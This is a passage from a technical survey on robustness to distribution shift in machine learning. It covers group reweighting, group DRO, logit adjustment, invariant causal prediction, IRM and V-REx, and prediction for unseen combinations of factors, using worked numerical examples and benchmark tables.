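| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Groups given equal weight still end up with different losses, because some are harder to fit than others. On MultiNLI, reweighting seems to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the rest. If the loss is non-convex, better weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. With a convex loss, some fixed weighting always has the group DRO solution among its minimisers.

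### Correcting the scores instead of the losses

Logit adjustment leaves the examples alone and corrects the classifier's *logits*, the scores it computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) credits the method to Menon and colleagues and notes that it is consistent with minimising the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each label. The derivation in *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule. The probability p_train(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) times π_y, the label's share of the training set. Subtracting log π_y from the logit z_y removes that second factor:

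$$z_y^{\text{adjusted}} = z_y - \tau \log \pi_y$$

With τ = 1, the adjusted scores suit a target where every label is equally common. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies the method to photographs of snakes, where the most common species has 6,472 images and the rarest has 5. An engineer can make the correction after training, as above, or add τ log π_y to the logits during training and leave it out at test time.

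The usual form uses the labels *y* but no group labels, so it cannot correct for the link between bird and background in Waterbirds. The training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the adjustment multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 3.3 for every image. A classifier that relied on the background alone would give a waterbird on land a 1.6% probability of being a waterbird. The adjustment would raise this to 5%, and the classifier would still predict "landbird". *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the method assumes p(x|y) stays the same, as under label shift. This is false for Waterbirds, where waterbirds appear on land much more often at test time than in training.

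The same derivation works for groups if the training data has group labels. The engineer trains a classifier to recognise all four combinations, subtracts the log of each combination's share of the training data from its score, converts the scores into probabilities and adds the two probabilities for each bird type. This requires background labels in training but not at test time. The correction is undefined for a combination with no training examples, because it would require the log of zero.

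### Why the effect of weights fades in large networks

A straight line fitted to a curve can only reduce some errors by increasing others, but a large neural network can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton tested whether weighting the examples still matters when the network can do this. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images for 1,000 passes through the data (*epochs*), weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect later faded. By the end, networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

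A clear picture of a cat should be labelled a cat whatever the weights, so the ideal classifier does not depend on them. This could explain why the weights had so little effect, so Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label. The weights still made little difference as long as the network could fit the wrong labels too. Their effect faded slowly, however. BERT, a language model that engineers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before the effect of the more extreme weights stabilised.

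Once a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, it can reduce the usual loss further only by scaling up its parameters, and the examples nearest the boundary then dominate the loss. The boundary moves towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, whose position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

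*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the labels. Every weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ordinary training.

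Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that the difference between the predictions of reweighted and ordinary training vanishes as a network's width grows. The theorem assumes endless training, a small learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for a network that stops training earlier. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

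### Keeping the weights effective

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds are consistent with the theory about what has to change. An *L2 penalty* adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and *early stopping* ends training before the network fits every training example.

| Worst-group test accuracy, Waterbirds | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, 300 epochs | 60.0% | 76.9% |
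| Penalty 10,000 times stronger | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Standard penalty, one epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Both remedies helped group DRO but made ordinary training (ERM) much worse, because a network that can't fit every example fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ERM under standard settings. That is true on CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1%, but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 17 points higher.

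Adding C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of training images in the group, improved the result further. Small groups have larger gaps between training and test performance, and the extra term makes the algorithm give them more weight. With C = 2, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

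The drawback is that the penalty now affects how much the weights count. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weighting, whereas dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They have no principled way to choose the penalty that produces the intended correction, so an engineer has to tune it on validation data. Waterbirds makes this unusually easy because its validation set has equal numbers of each bird type on each background. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set.

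A simpler remedy is to discard examples until the groups are equal in size. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all. Idrissi and colleagues found that this did about as well as reweighting, which should do better by effective sample size because it keeps the equivalent of 652 images.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | Discarding | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
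| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Average of four datasets | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

The effective sample size calculation treats the classifier as fixed, but a network can also memorise examples during training. In a synthetic example from Idrissi and colleagues, a classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on the misleading clue for the large groups and memorised the small groups by their random noise. Reweighting solved the problem only if training stopped at the right moment. When they discarded examples to balance the groups, the clue no longer predicted the label, and the classifier learned the reliable feature. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for classifiers with the widest margin, discarding examples in this way can help when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. The decision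 boundary of these classifiers depends on the extreme examples, and a larger group tends to contain more of them.

Group DRO's lead in the average comes mostly from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. On Waterbirds, the differences between the methods that use group labels are within the margin of error. Ordinary training scored 85.5% there, compared with 63.7% in the earlier comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, which probably accounts for much of the gap. When they selected settings without group labels in the validation set, every method's score fell by between 10 and 24 points on average, so if labelling is expensive, it makes sense to label the validation set first.

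### When the weights have to be estimated

The weights for Waterbirds come from group counts, but in other cases the ratio of target to training density is often unknown, and recent research has concentrated on estimating it. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the weights matter early in training and lose their effect later.

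*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights when no single example has a reliable label. It uses two sets of unlabelled examples with different, known proportions of positives, plus a small amount of the same kind of data from the target. Because the target data carry some information about labels, the method need not assume covariate shift or any other particular type of shift. One application is computer security, where labels for malicious traffic are noisy and new types of attack keep changing the data.

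Fang and colleagues estimate the weights while the network trains, using a small labelled sample from the target. In one version, they choose weights for each batch that bring the weighted training loss close to the loss on the target sample, then update the network using the weighted loss. An earlier method solved this matching problem completely for every batch. Fang and colleagues take only a few gradient steps from the previous weights, and report equal or better accuracy in much less time.

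Zhai and colleagues' result still applies when the weights change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Mislabelled data can be an exception. One of Fang and colleagues' tests uses ImageNet photographs with 40% label noise. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" can appear in training but not in a correctly labelled target, so its ideal weight is zero. This is the harmless kind of support change, and a weight of zero keeps the network from fitting the wrong label.

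## Learning predictors that hold across environments

Invariance methods need training data from several environments but, unlike reweighting, do not need group labels or knowledge of the target. They search for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in all these environments, and assume the relation will hold in new ones.

A small case shows what can go wrong without such a method. Suppose an electricity company predicts demand, Y, from two inputs: how cold the day is, X₁, and the reading of a meter in the local substation, X₂. In suitable units,

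$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = a\,Y + N_2$$

where X₁ and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Cold weather raises demand in the same way everywhere, so X₁ is a stable feature. The meter's setting *a* is 1 in town A and 2 in town B. In the test town, the installers connected the meter backwards, so *a* is −1. The meter reading is a *spurious* feature: it helps with prediction in training, but its relation to demand changes between environments. A linear predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ has the mean squared error

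$$R_a(v) = (1 - v_1 - a v_2)^2 + (1 - a v_2)^2 + v_2^2$$

| Predictor | Weights (v₁, v₂) | Town A | Town B | Test town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on A and B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Group DRO on A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Cold only | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always predict the average | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the test town, the predictor from ordinary training does worse than one that ignores both inputs. Reweighting towns A and B doesn't help, because training on any mixture of the two still gives the meter a positive weight.

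### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. If a set consists of exactly the direct causes of Y, and nobody interferes with Y itself, then the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in every environment. A set that leaves out a cause, or adds an effect of Y such as the meter reading, may lack this property. Their method tests every set of inputs for it. The faster of their two versions for linear models has four steps:

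1. Choose a set of inputs and regress Y on them, using the pooled data from all environments.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the actual values minus the predicted ones. Compare the residuals in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances. Reject the set if the differences are significant at a chosen level α, after a correction for the number of tests.
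3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Report the inputs that appear in every set that survived.

With enough data from towns A and B, the tests would give these results:

| Set of inputs | Residual variance, A | Residual variance, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | Survives |
| Cold | 1.00 | 1.00 | Survives |
| Meter | 0.75 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| Cold and meter | 0.56 | 0.24 | Rejected |

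The two surviving sets have no input in common, so the method identifies no causes. Identifying cold as a cause requires towns where the variance of demand differs. If the variance of X₁ were 4 in town B, the variance of demand would be 5 there and 2 in town A. The empty set would then fail, and only the set with cold alone would survive. Peters and colleagues give a real example from experiments that disabled genes in turn. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the disturbed cells than in the undisturbed ones, which rules out the empty set. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant.

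The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every input it reports belongs to the true set. It can report an input from outside that set only if the tests reject the true set, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee holds even if the environments are too similar to be informative, but the method will then probably report no inputs.

An engineer with a single dataset can create environments by splitting it, as long as Y does not affect the variable used for the split. Splitting the electricity data by year would be safe, but splitting by meter reading would not, because demand affects the reading. The main practical limit is the number of input sets to test, which doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs require more than a million regressions.

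### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of inputs makes little sense for photographs, because no individual pixel causes the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the stable features as well as the predictor. In *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a representation Φ turns the input into features, and a final layer *w* turns the features into a prediction. The objective has two levels:

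$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every environment } e$$

The outer level minimises the total risk. The inner level requires the same final layer to be the best one in each environment separately. If Φ passes on both cold and the meter reading, the best weights are (0.5, 0.5) in town A and (0.2, 0.4) in town B, so no single *w* meets the requirement. If Φ passes on only cold, the best weight is 1 in both towns.

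This objective is hard to optimise, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy weight *w* fixed at 1, and penalises the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

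If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. For the predictor with weights (0.4, 0.4), the gradient is −0.48 in town A, where the predictions are too small, and +0.48 in town B, where they are too large. Ordinary training can end at this predictor because the two gradients cancel, but IRMv1 squares them before adding, so the penalty is positive. For the predictor that uses only cold, both gradients are zero.

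Two towns are still not enough to single out cold alone. The predictor −0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ also has a gradient of zero in both. Its errors are 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, which add up to the same total as for cold alone, so the IRMv1 objective is equal for the two predictors. In the test town, this predictor's error is 6.5. With a third town where *a* = 3, the only predictors without a penalty are cold alone and the one that always predicts the average, which has a higher error.

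Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM finds relations that hold in all environments if the training environments are varied enough. Their theorem requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows, though two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models.

### Penalising differences in risk

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* presents a simpler penalty, called V-REx, which acts on the risks themselves:

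$$\min_f \; \sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

With β = 0, this is ordinary training. A large β forces the risks to be nearly equal, even if some have to rise. In the electricity example, ordinary training produces risks of 0.56 and 0.24, whose variance is 0.0256. Predicting from cold alone gives a higher risk in both towns, but the two risks are equal, so their variance is zero.

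The name comes from a comparison with group DRO, which protects against mixtures of the training environments. A mixture has no negative weights, so its risk lies between the lowest and highest training risks. Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights, as long as all the weights add to one. Weights of 2 on town A and −1 on town B give a risk of 2 × 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.88, which is the risk the predictor would have in a town that differs from B in the same direction as A but twice as much. Some of these combinations imply negative probabilities, so no such town could exist. A predictor with the same risk in every training town has that risk under every combination.

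Equal risks in two towns do not guarantee a stable predictor. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give a risk of 0.5 in both A and B, which is lower than the risk of cold alone, so V-REx would choose them and fail in the test town, as group DRO does. In a third town with *a* = 3, their risk would be 1.5, and cold alone has the lowest risk of the predictors whose risks are equal in all three towns. Krueger and colleagues' theorem for linear models requires three different interventions on each input for a similar reason. For a wrong predictor, equal risks lead to a quadratic equation, which at most two values of an intervention can satisfy. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) likewise concludes that whether V-REx extrapolates successfully depends on how diverse the training environments are.

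V-REx and IRM have different weaknesses. Suppose the noise in demand had variance 4 in town B. A predictor using cold alone would then have risks of 1 and 4 in the two towns, and V-REx would penalise it even though it is the right predictor. IRM would not, because the best weight on cold would still be 1 in both towns. V-REx works better when how often each input occurs also changes between environments, because its penalty is sensitive to any shift that affects the risk.

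Both methods became known for their results on Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit is below five, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Next, they coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

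| Colored MNIST | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A perfect classifier of digit shapes would score 75%, so IRM and V-REx come close to the best possible result. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) includes a control experiment where the label is unrelated to the digit and only the colour is informative. Comparing scores with and without this change shows that IRM and V-REx learn from the digit, whereas ordinary training and group DRO do not.

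These results depend heavily on tuning. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the scores they list came from settings tuned on the test set, which an engineer facing an unknown environment can't do. They also made versions of the dataset in which the frequency of classes, digits or shades differs between environments, and tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the more extreme levels, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx beat it with only 2% to 24% of the settings.

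### What may leave the training range

Zhang and colleagues group invariance with methods that typically assume shared support, but invariance does not require this assumption for the spurious feature. The predictor that uses only cold gives the meter no weight, so a meter reading of a million in the test town would not affect it. The error of the predictor with weights (0.4, 0.4) would grow without limit as the meter reading increased.

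Suppose the stable feature, X₁, never exceeded 3 in the training towns, and the test town has a day at 6. The linear predictor gives a demand of 6. This is correct if demand keeps rising with the cold, but not if every heater already runs at full power at 3. Data from more towns with the same range of weather would not show which is the case.

Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of invariance has the same limit. It requires the average label for given features to be equal across environments, but only for feature values that the environments share. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, one of two fictional students says that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of the training environments. The students discuss addressing this by assuming that the final layer has a simple form, such as a linear one. A relation that holds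 in each environment may then also hold in regions that none of them covers.

Linear causal models extrapolate because they assume linearity. Peters and colleagues let the inputs have any distribution in each environment, without requiring overlap, but they assume a linear equation with the same coefficients everywhere. Once the data have determined the coefficients, the equation gives a prediction for any input. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann are therefore right that invariance methods, which they call "structural", don't need overlap as long as the assumed structure is correct outside the training range.

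For classification, a linear form is not enough. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies labels that depend on which side of a flat boundary the stable features lie. Suppose the stable features are a bird's bill length and leg length, and the training birds form two separate clusters. Many straight lines pass through the gap between the clusters and classify every training bird correctly. These lines disagree about birds with other proportions, and no amount of data from the same clusters can show which line is right. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, whenever the stable features are bounded and leave such a gap, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment that their model allows. A class label only indicates which side of the boundary an example is on, but regression avoids the problem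 because its labels are numbers, and enough numbers determine the slope.

Overlap in the stable features is still not enough for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example of two binary features, which we can read as a bird's shape (1 for waterbird) and its background (1 for water). The shape determines the label, and the background matches it most of the time. Consider a classifier that predicts "waterbird" when

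$$\text{shape} + 0.9 \times \text{background} > 0.95$$

The classifier is right for all four combinations of bird and background, so its error is zero in every environment and it satisfies IRM's constraint however many environments there are. But if a new kind of background had a value of 2, the classifier would classify every landbird in front of it as a waterbird.

Ahuja and colleagues' remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which chooses the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict well. If the background matches the shape 90% of the time, the two features together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, while the shape alone has 1 bit and predicts equally well. The bottleneck therefore discards the background. The table gives their results for data in which the stable features contain all the input's information about the label. The first row also assumes a gap between the classes.

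| Task | Stable features stay in the training support | Spurious features stay in the training support | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classification | No | Yes or no | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Linear classification | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Linear classification | Yes | Yes | Works | Works | Works |
| Linear regression | No | No | Works | Works | Works |

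The electricity example is a regression where the meter provides information about demand that the temperature does not. Ordinary training fails here, while IRM works if it has enough environments. For classification with informative spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRM succeeds, but the proof assumes complete overlap for both the stable and the spurious features.

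The bottleneck is not fully reliable in practice. On one synthetic classification task with three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42% and IRM had 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero. With six environments and the bottleneck, ordinary training had an error of 2%, but IRM had 43%.

### Failures in practice

In *DomainBed* (2020), a suite of tests for domain generalisation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably beat ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of its datasets, using only validation data from the training environments to choose settings. Three of the four contain photographs or other pictures of objects, from different sources or in different styles.

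| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, the largest gain is 0.7 points and the largest loss is 1.3. Even on Colored MNIST, the earlier advantage of about 50 points has disappeared. DomainBed averages over several choices of test environment, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The choice of settings probably matters too, because a classifier that uses colour scores higher than one that ignores it when the validation data come from the training environments. These scores date from 2020 and don't show how the methods compare on the much larger pretrained models of 2025 and 2026.

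How the labels were made could explain part of the result. In Colored MNIST, the labels are randomly flipped before the colours are assigned, so the colour contains information about the label that the digit does not. Ahuja and colleagues describe a variant in which the digit contains all the information about the label, and IRM did no better than ordinary training on it. They argue that most human-labelled datasets are like this variant, because people label the object and ignore the background.

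IRMv1 can also miss a stable feature when one exists. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that it failed most clearly on versions of Colored MNIST where the colour, rather than the digit, has a fixed relation to the label.

Training sometimes fails to reach the right predictor even though it is a solution. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the objectives of IRMv1 and V-REx for a problem with two parameters. Along a path from the ordinary solution to the invariant one, the objective often has to rise before it falls, so gradient descent can get stuck near the predictor that relies on the spurious feature.

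### Leaving the support with a single example

IRM and V-REx learn a predictor before they see the target. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, use one training environment and a single unlabelled target example that lies outside its support. They assume that two hidden variables generate each input:

$$x = g(c, s), \qquad y = g_y(c)$$

The invariant variable *c* determines the label, and its value in the target must also occur in training. Only the changing variable *s*, such as the camera angle or the background, may take values outside the training support. If a method can recover *c* from the target example, a classifier trained on *c* will give the right label. Kong and colleagues prove that *c* can be recovered under either of two sets of assumptions.

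The first covers *dense* shifts, which may alter every pixel, as a change of camera angle does. It assumes that *c* takes a finite number of values and that *s* does not go too far:

$$\text{distance from } s_{\text{target}} \text{ to the training support} \;\le\; \frac{D}{2J}$$

D is the smallest distance between images of the target's class and images of any other class at the edge of the training support, and J is the fastest rate at which images change with *s*. Suppose the training photographs show cats only from the front, images of cats and other animals differ by at least 10 at the edge of that range, and turning the camera by one degree changes an image by at most 0.2. The theorem then covers another 25 degrees, because within that limit the image moves less than halfway towards another class. The method fits a generative model to the training data, then assigns the target example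 to a familiar value of *c* while keeping the change in *s* as small as possible.

The second set of assumptions covers *sparse* shifts, which affect only some parts of the input but may move *s* any distance. A cow on the moon is still recognisable because the new background doesn't change the cow's pixels. The unaffected part must be enough to determine *c*. If a shift removes the top stroke of a 7 so that it looks like a 1, the remaining pixels no longer show which digit it was. The unaffected pixels must also depend on one another, as the parts of a cow do, because the method uses this dependence to work out which pixels the shift didn't change.

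Kong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two classes. Their method classified 69% to 78% of the target examples correctly under dense shifts and 70% to 76% under sparse ones, while a model trained only on the source data scored between 45% and 59%. Each figure comes from 50 runs with one target example each, so its standard error is about six percentage points. The method clearly does better than guessing but falls well short of the exact recovery that the theorems guarantee with unlimited data. Accuracy under dense shifts did not fall steadily with distance, so the experiment does not show where the limit is.

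For photographs, they added a step inspired by the theory to an existing method that adapts a network to each test image. The step makes the network's prediction more confident, which should move the image's features towards familiar values of *c*. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, it improved accuracy for all but defocus, motion and zoom blur. For zoom blur, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 35.4%. The average of the 15 scores rose from 43.3% to 47.8%. The paper reports a smaller gain because its printed average for the older method, 45.9%, does not match the individual scores.

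Neither theorem applies if the label depends on the part of the input that lies outside the training support. Kong and colleagues note that extrapolation fails, for example, when a change makes the cow itself unrecognisable.

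## Predicting outcomes for unseen combinations

Sometimes the label depends on the part of the input that is new. A farmer who has tried a fertiliser on some plots and irrigation on others may want to predict the yield with both. An invariance method can't ignore the new part, because the yield depends on the pairing. The prediction has to rest on an assumption about how the two effects combine.

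### When effects add

Suppose the trials gave these average wheat yields, in tonnes per hectare:

| | Dry | Irrigated |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 4 | 5 |
| Fertiliser | 6 | ? |

The simplest assumption is additivity. Fertiliser raises the yield by 2 and irrigation raises it by 1, so both together should raise it by 3, from 4 to 7. The missing cell is therefore the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite cell: 6 + 5 − 4 = 7.

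Now suppose that irrigated plants take up more of the fertiliser, so that the true yield with both is 9. A full description of the table then needs an interaction term, γ:

$$y = \mu + a F + b W + \gamma F W$$

Here F is 1 with fertiliser and 0 without, W is the same for irrigation, and the values are μ = 4, a = 2, b = 1 and γ = 2. In the three cells with data, at least one of F and W is zero, so the γFW term is zero. The training data would look the same if γ were 0 or −5. A million more plots in those cells would make the estimates of μ, a and b more precise, but the prediction for the fourth cell would still be 2 too low. Testing on held-out plots from the same three cells would not reveal the error either.

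Additivity also depends on the scale of measurement. If fertiliser multiplies the yield by 1.5 and irrigation multiplies it by 1.25, the two together give 4 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 7.5 tonnes. The effects are then additive on the logarithm of the yield rather than on the yield itself. Both rules fit the three known cells perfectly, so choosing between 7 and 7.5 requires knowledge about crops.

### Which missing cells the data determine

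In a larger table, additivity determines some empty cells but not others. In the next table, plain numbers are measured yields and numbers in brackets follow from additivity.

| | Dry | Sprinkler | Drip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 4 | (5) | ? |
| Manure | 6 | 7 | ? |
| Nitrate | (7) | 8 | ? |
| Compost | ? | ? | 9 |

Nobody has tried nitrate on dry land, but we can predict its yield from a chain of measured cells. On sprinkler plots, nitrate gave 8 tonnes and manure gave 7. Manure gave 6 tonnes on dry land, so nitrate should give 1 tonne more there, or 7. Written as a sum with alternating signs, this is 8 − 7 + 6 = 7.

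For two factors, the general rule is a connectivity condition. Draw a point for every row and every column, and a line between a row and a column wherever their shared cell has data. Additivity determines an empty cell exactly when some path of lines connects its row to its column. Compost and drip irrigation have a line between them but none to the rest of the table, so all the cells marked with a question mark stay open. A single trial of compost on dry land would connect the two parts and determine every remaining cell. (The question of how many combinations to collect comes up again when no assumption can be defended.)

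Marginal coverage is therefore not enough. Suppose a bird dataset contains only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, with average brightnesses of 40 and 70. Both bird types and both backgrounds occur in training, but the difference of 30 could come from the bird, the background or both. Additivity implies that the averages for the two missing combinations add up to 110, but it does not determine how that total is divided between them.

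If additivity holds, the two diagonals of any rectangle in the table should have equal sums, so data for all four corners can test the assumption. Yields of 4, 5, 6 and 9 fail this test, since 4 + 9 is 13 and 5 + 6 is 11. Passing the test supports additivity for those four cells, but an interaction could still exist in an unmeasured cell.

### The discrete affine hull

With three or more factors, a chain of shared values no longer guarantees a prediction. Suppose the farmer adds pesticide as a third factor and has tried only three combinations: no treatment, fertiliser with irrigation, and irrigation with pesticide. Each factor has been both on and off, and shared values link all three trials. Yet additivity doesn't determine the outcome of any of the five missing combinations, because the trials give only the sum of the fertiliser and irrigation effects and the sum of the irrigation and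 pesticide effects.

The general condition uses *one-hot codes*. The code of a combination is a list with one position for every value of every factor, with a 1 for each value present and a 0 everywhere else. Under additivity, the outcome is the sum of the contributions of the values present. So if the code of a new combination *z* is a weighted sum of the codes of seen combinations, its outcome is the same weighted sum of their outcomes:

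$$\text{code}(z) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \text{code}(z_k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad y(z) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, y(z_k), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

The combinations that meet this condition form the *discrete affine hull* of the seen combinations. Mahajan and colleagues use it to describe which combinations a classifier with additive energies can handle. The weights may be negative, as for nitrate on dry land, where they are 1, −1 and 1. Without negative weights, no missing combination would qualify, because every code is a corner of a cube and lies outside the convex hull of the others. If a combination lies outside the discrete affine hull, two additive rules can make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions for that combination.

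Case B of the Waterbirds table meets the condition because three of its four cells have data. So does any design that tries the factors one at a time and also includes a trial with none of them. For three treatments,

$$y(\text{all three}) = y(\text{first}) + y(\text{second}) + y(\text{third}) - 2\,y(\text{none})$$

The weights also affect how noisy the prediction is. If the four averages have independent errors of equal variance, the prediction's variance is that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. Here the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, so the prediction is much less precise than any of the four averages, even if additivity holds exactly.

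### Low-rank tables

A weaker assumption than additivity permits some interactions. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, represent each value of the first factor, x, by a list of numbers f(x) and each value of the second, y, by a list g(y). To predict the average label z, they multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, y] = \langle f(x), g(y) \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{r} f_i(x)\, g_i(y)$$

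This form is called *bilinear*, and the smallest list length *r* that reproduces a table is the table's *rank*. A table of rank one is purely multiplicative, like the one that gave 7.5 tonnes. An additive table has rank two at most, because a + b equals the product of the lists (a, 1) and (1, b). But most tables of rank two are not additive. Suppose the farmer has also tried a double dose of fertiliser and a mulch that keeps irrigated soil moist:

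| | Dry | Irrigated | Irrigated and mulched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fertiliser | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Double dose | 7 | 11 | ? |

In both complete rows, the third number is twice the second, minus the first. If the table has rank two, the same relation must hold in the last row, which gives 2 × 11 − 7 = 15. Additivity would give 9, 12, 13 or 14, depending on which three cells the farmer used. Because these predictions differ, the data contradict additivity.

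This calculation has a general form. Sort the rows and columns so that the missing cells form the bottom-right block, M₂₂, of a larger table. If the top-left block, M₁₁, is square and invertible and has the same rank as the whole table, then

$$M_{22} = M_{21}\, M_{11}^{-1}\, M_{12}$$

The rank condition is essential. If the yields were changed so that every known row was a multiple of the first, the top-left block would have rank one, and any number in the missing cell would keep the rank of the table at two or below. Mulch could, for example, have an effect that appears only with a double dose. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every feature that matters in the missing block also varies in the top-left block. If one of these features varies only slightly there, small errors in the known cells become large errors in the prediction.

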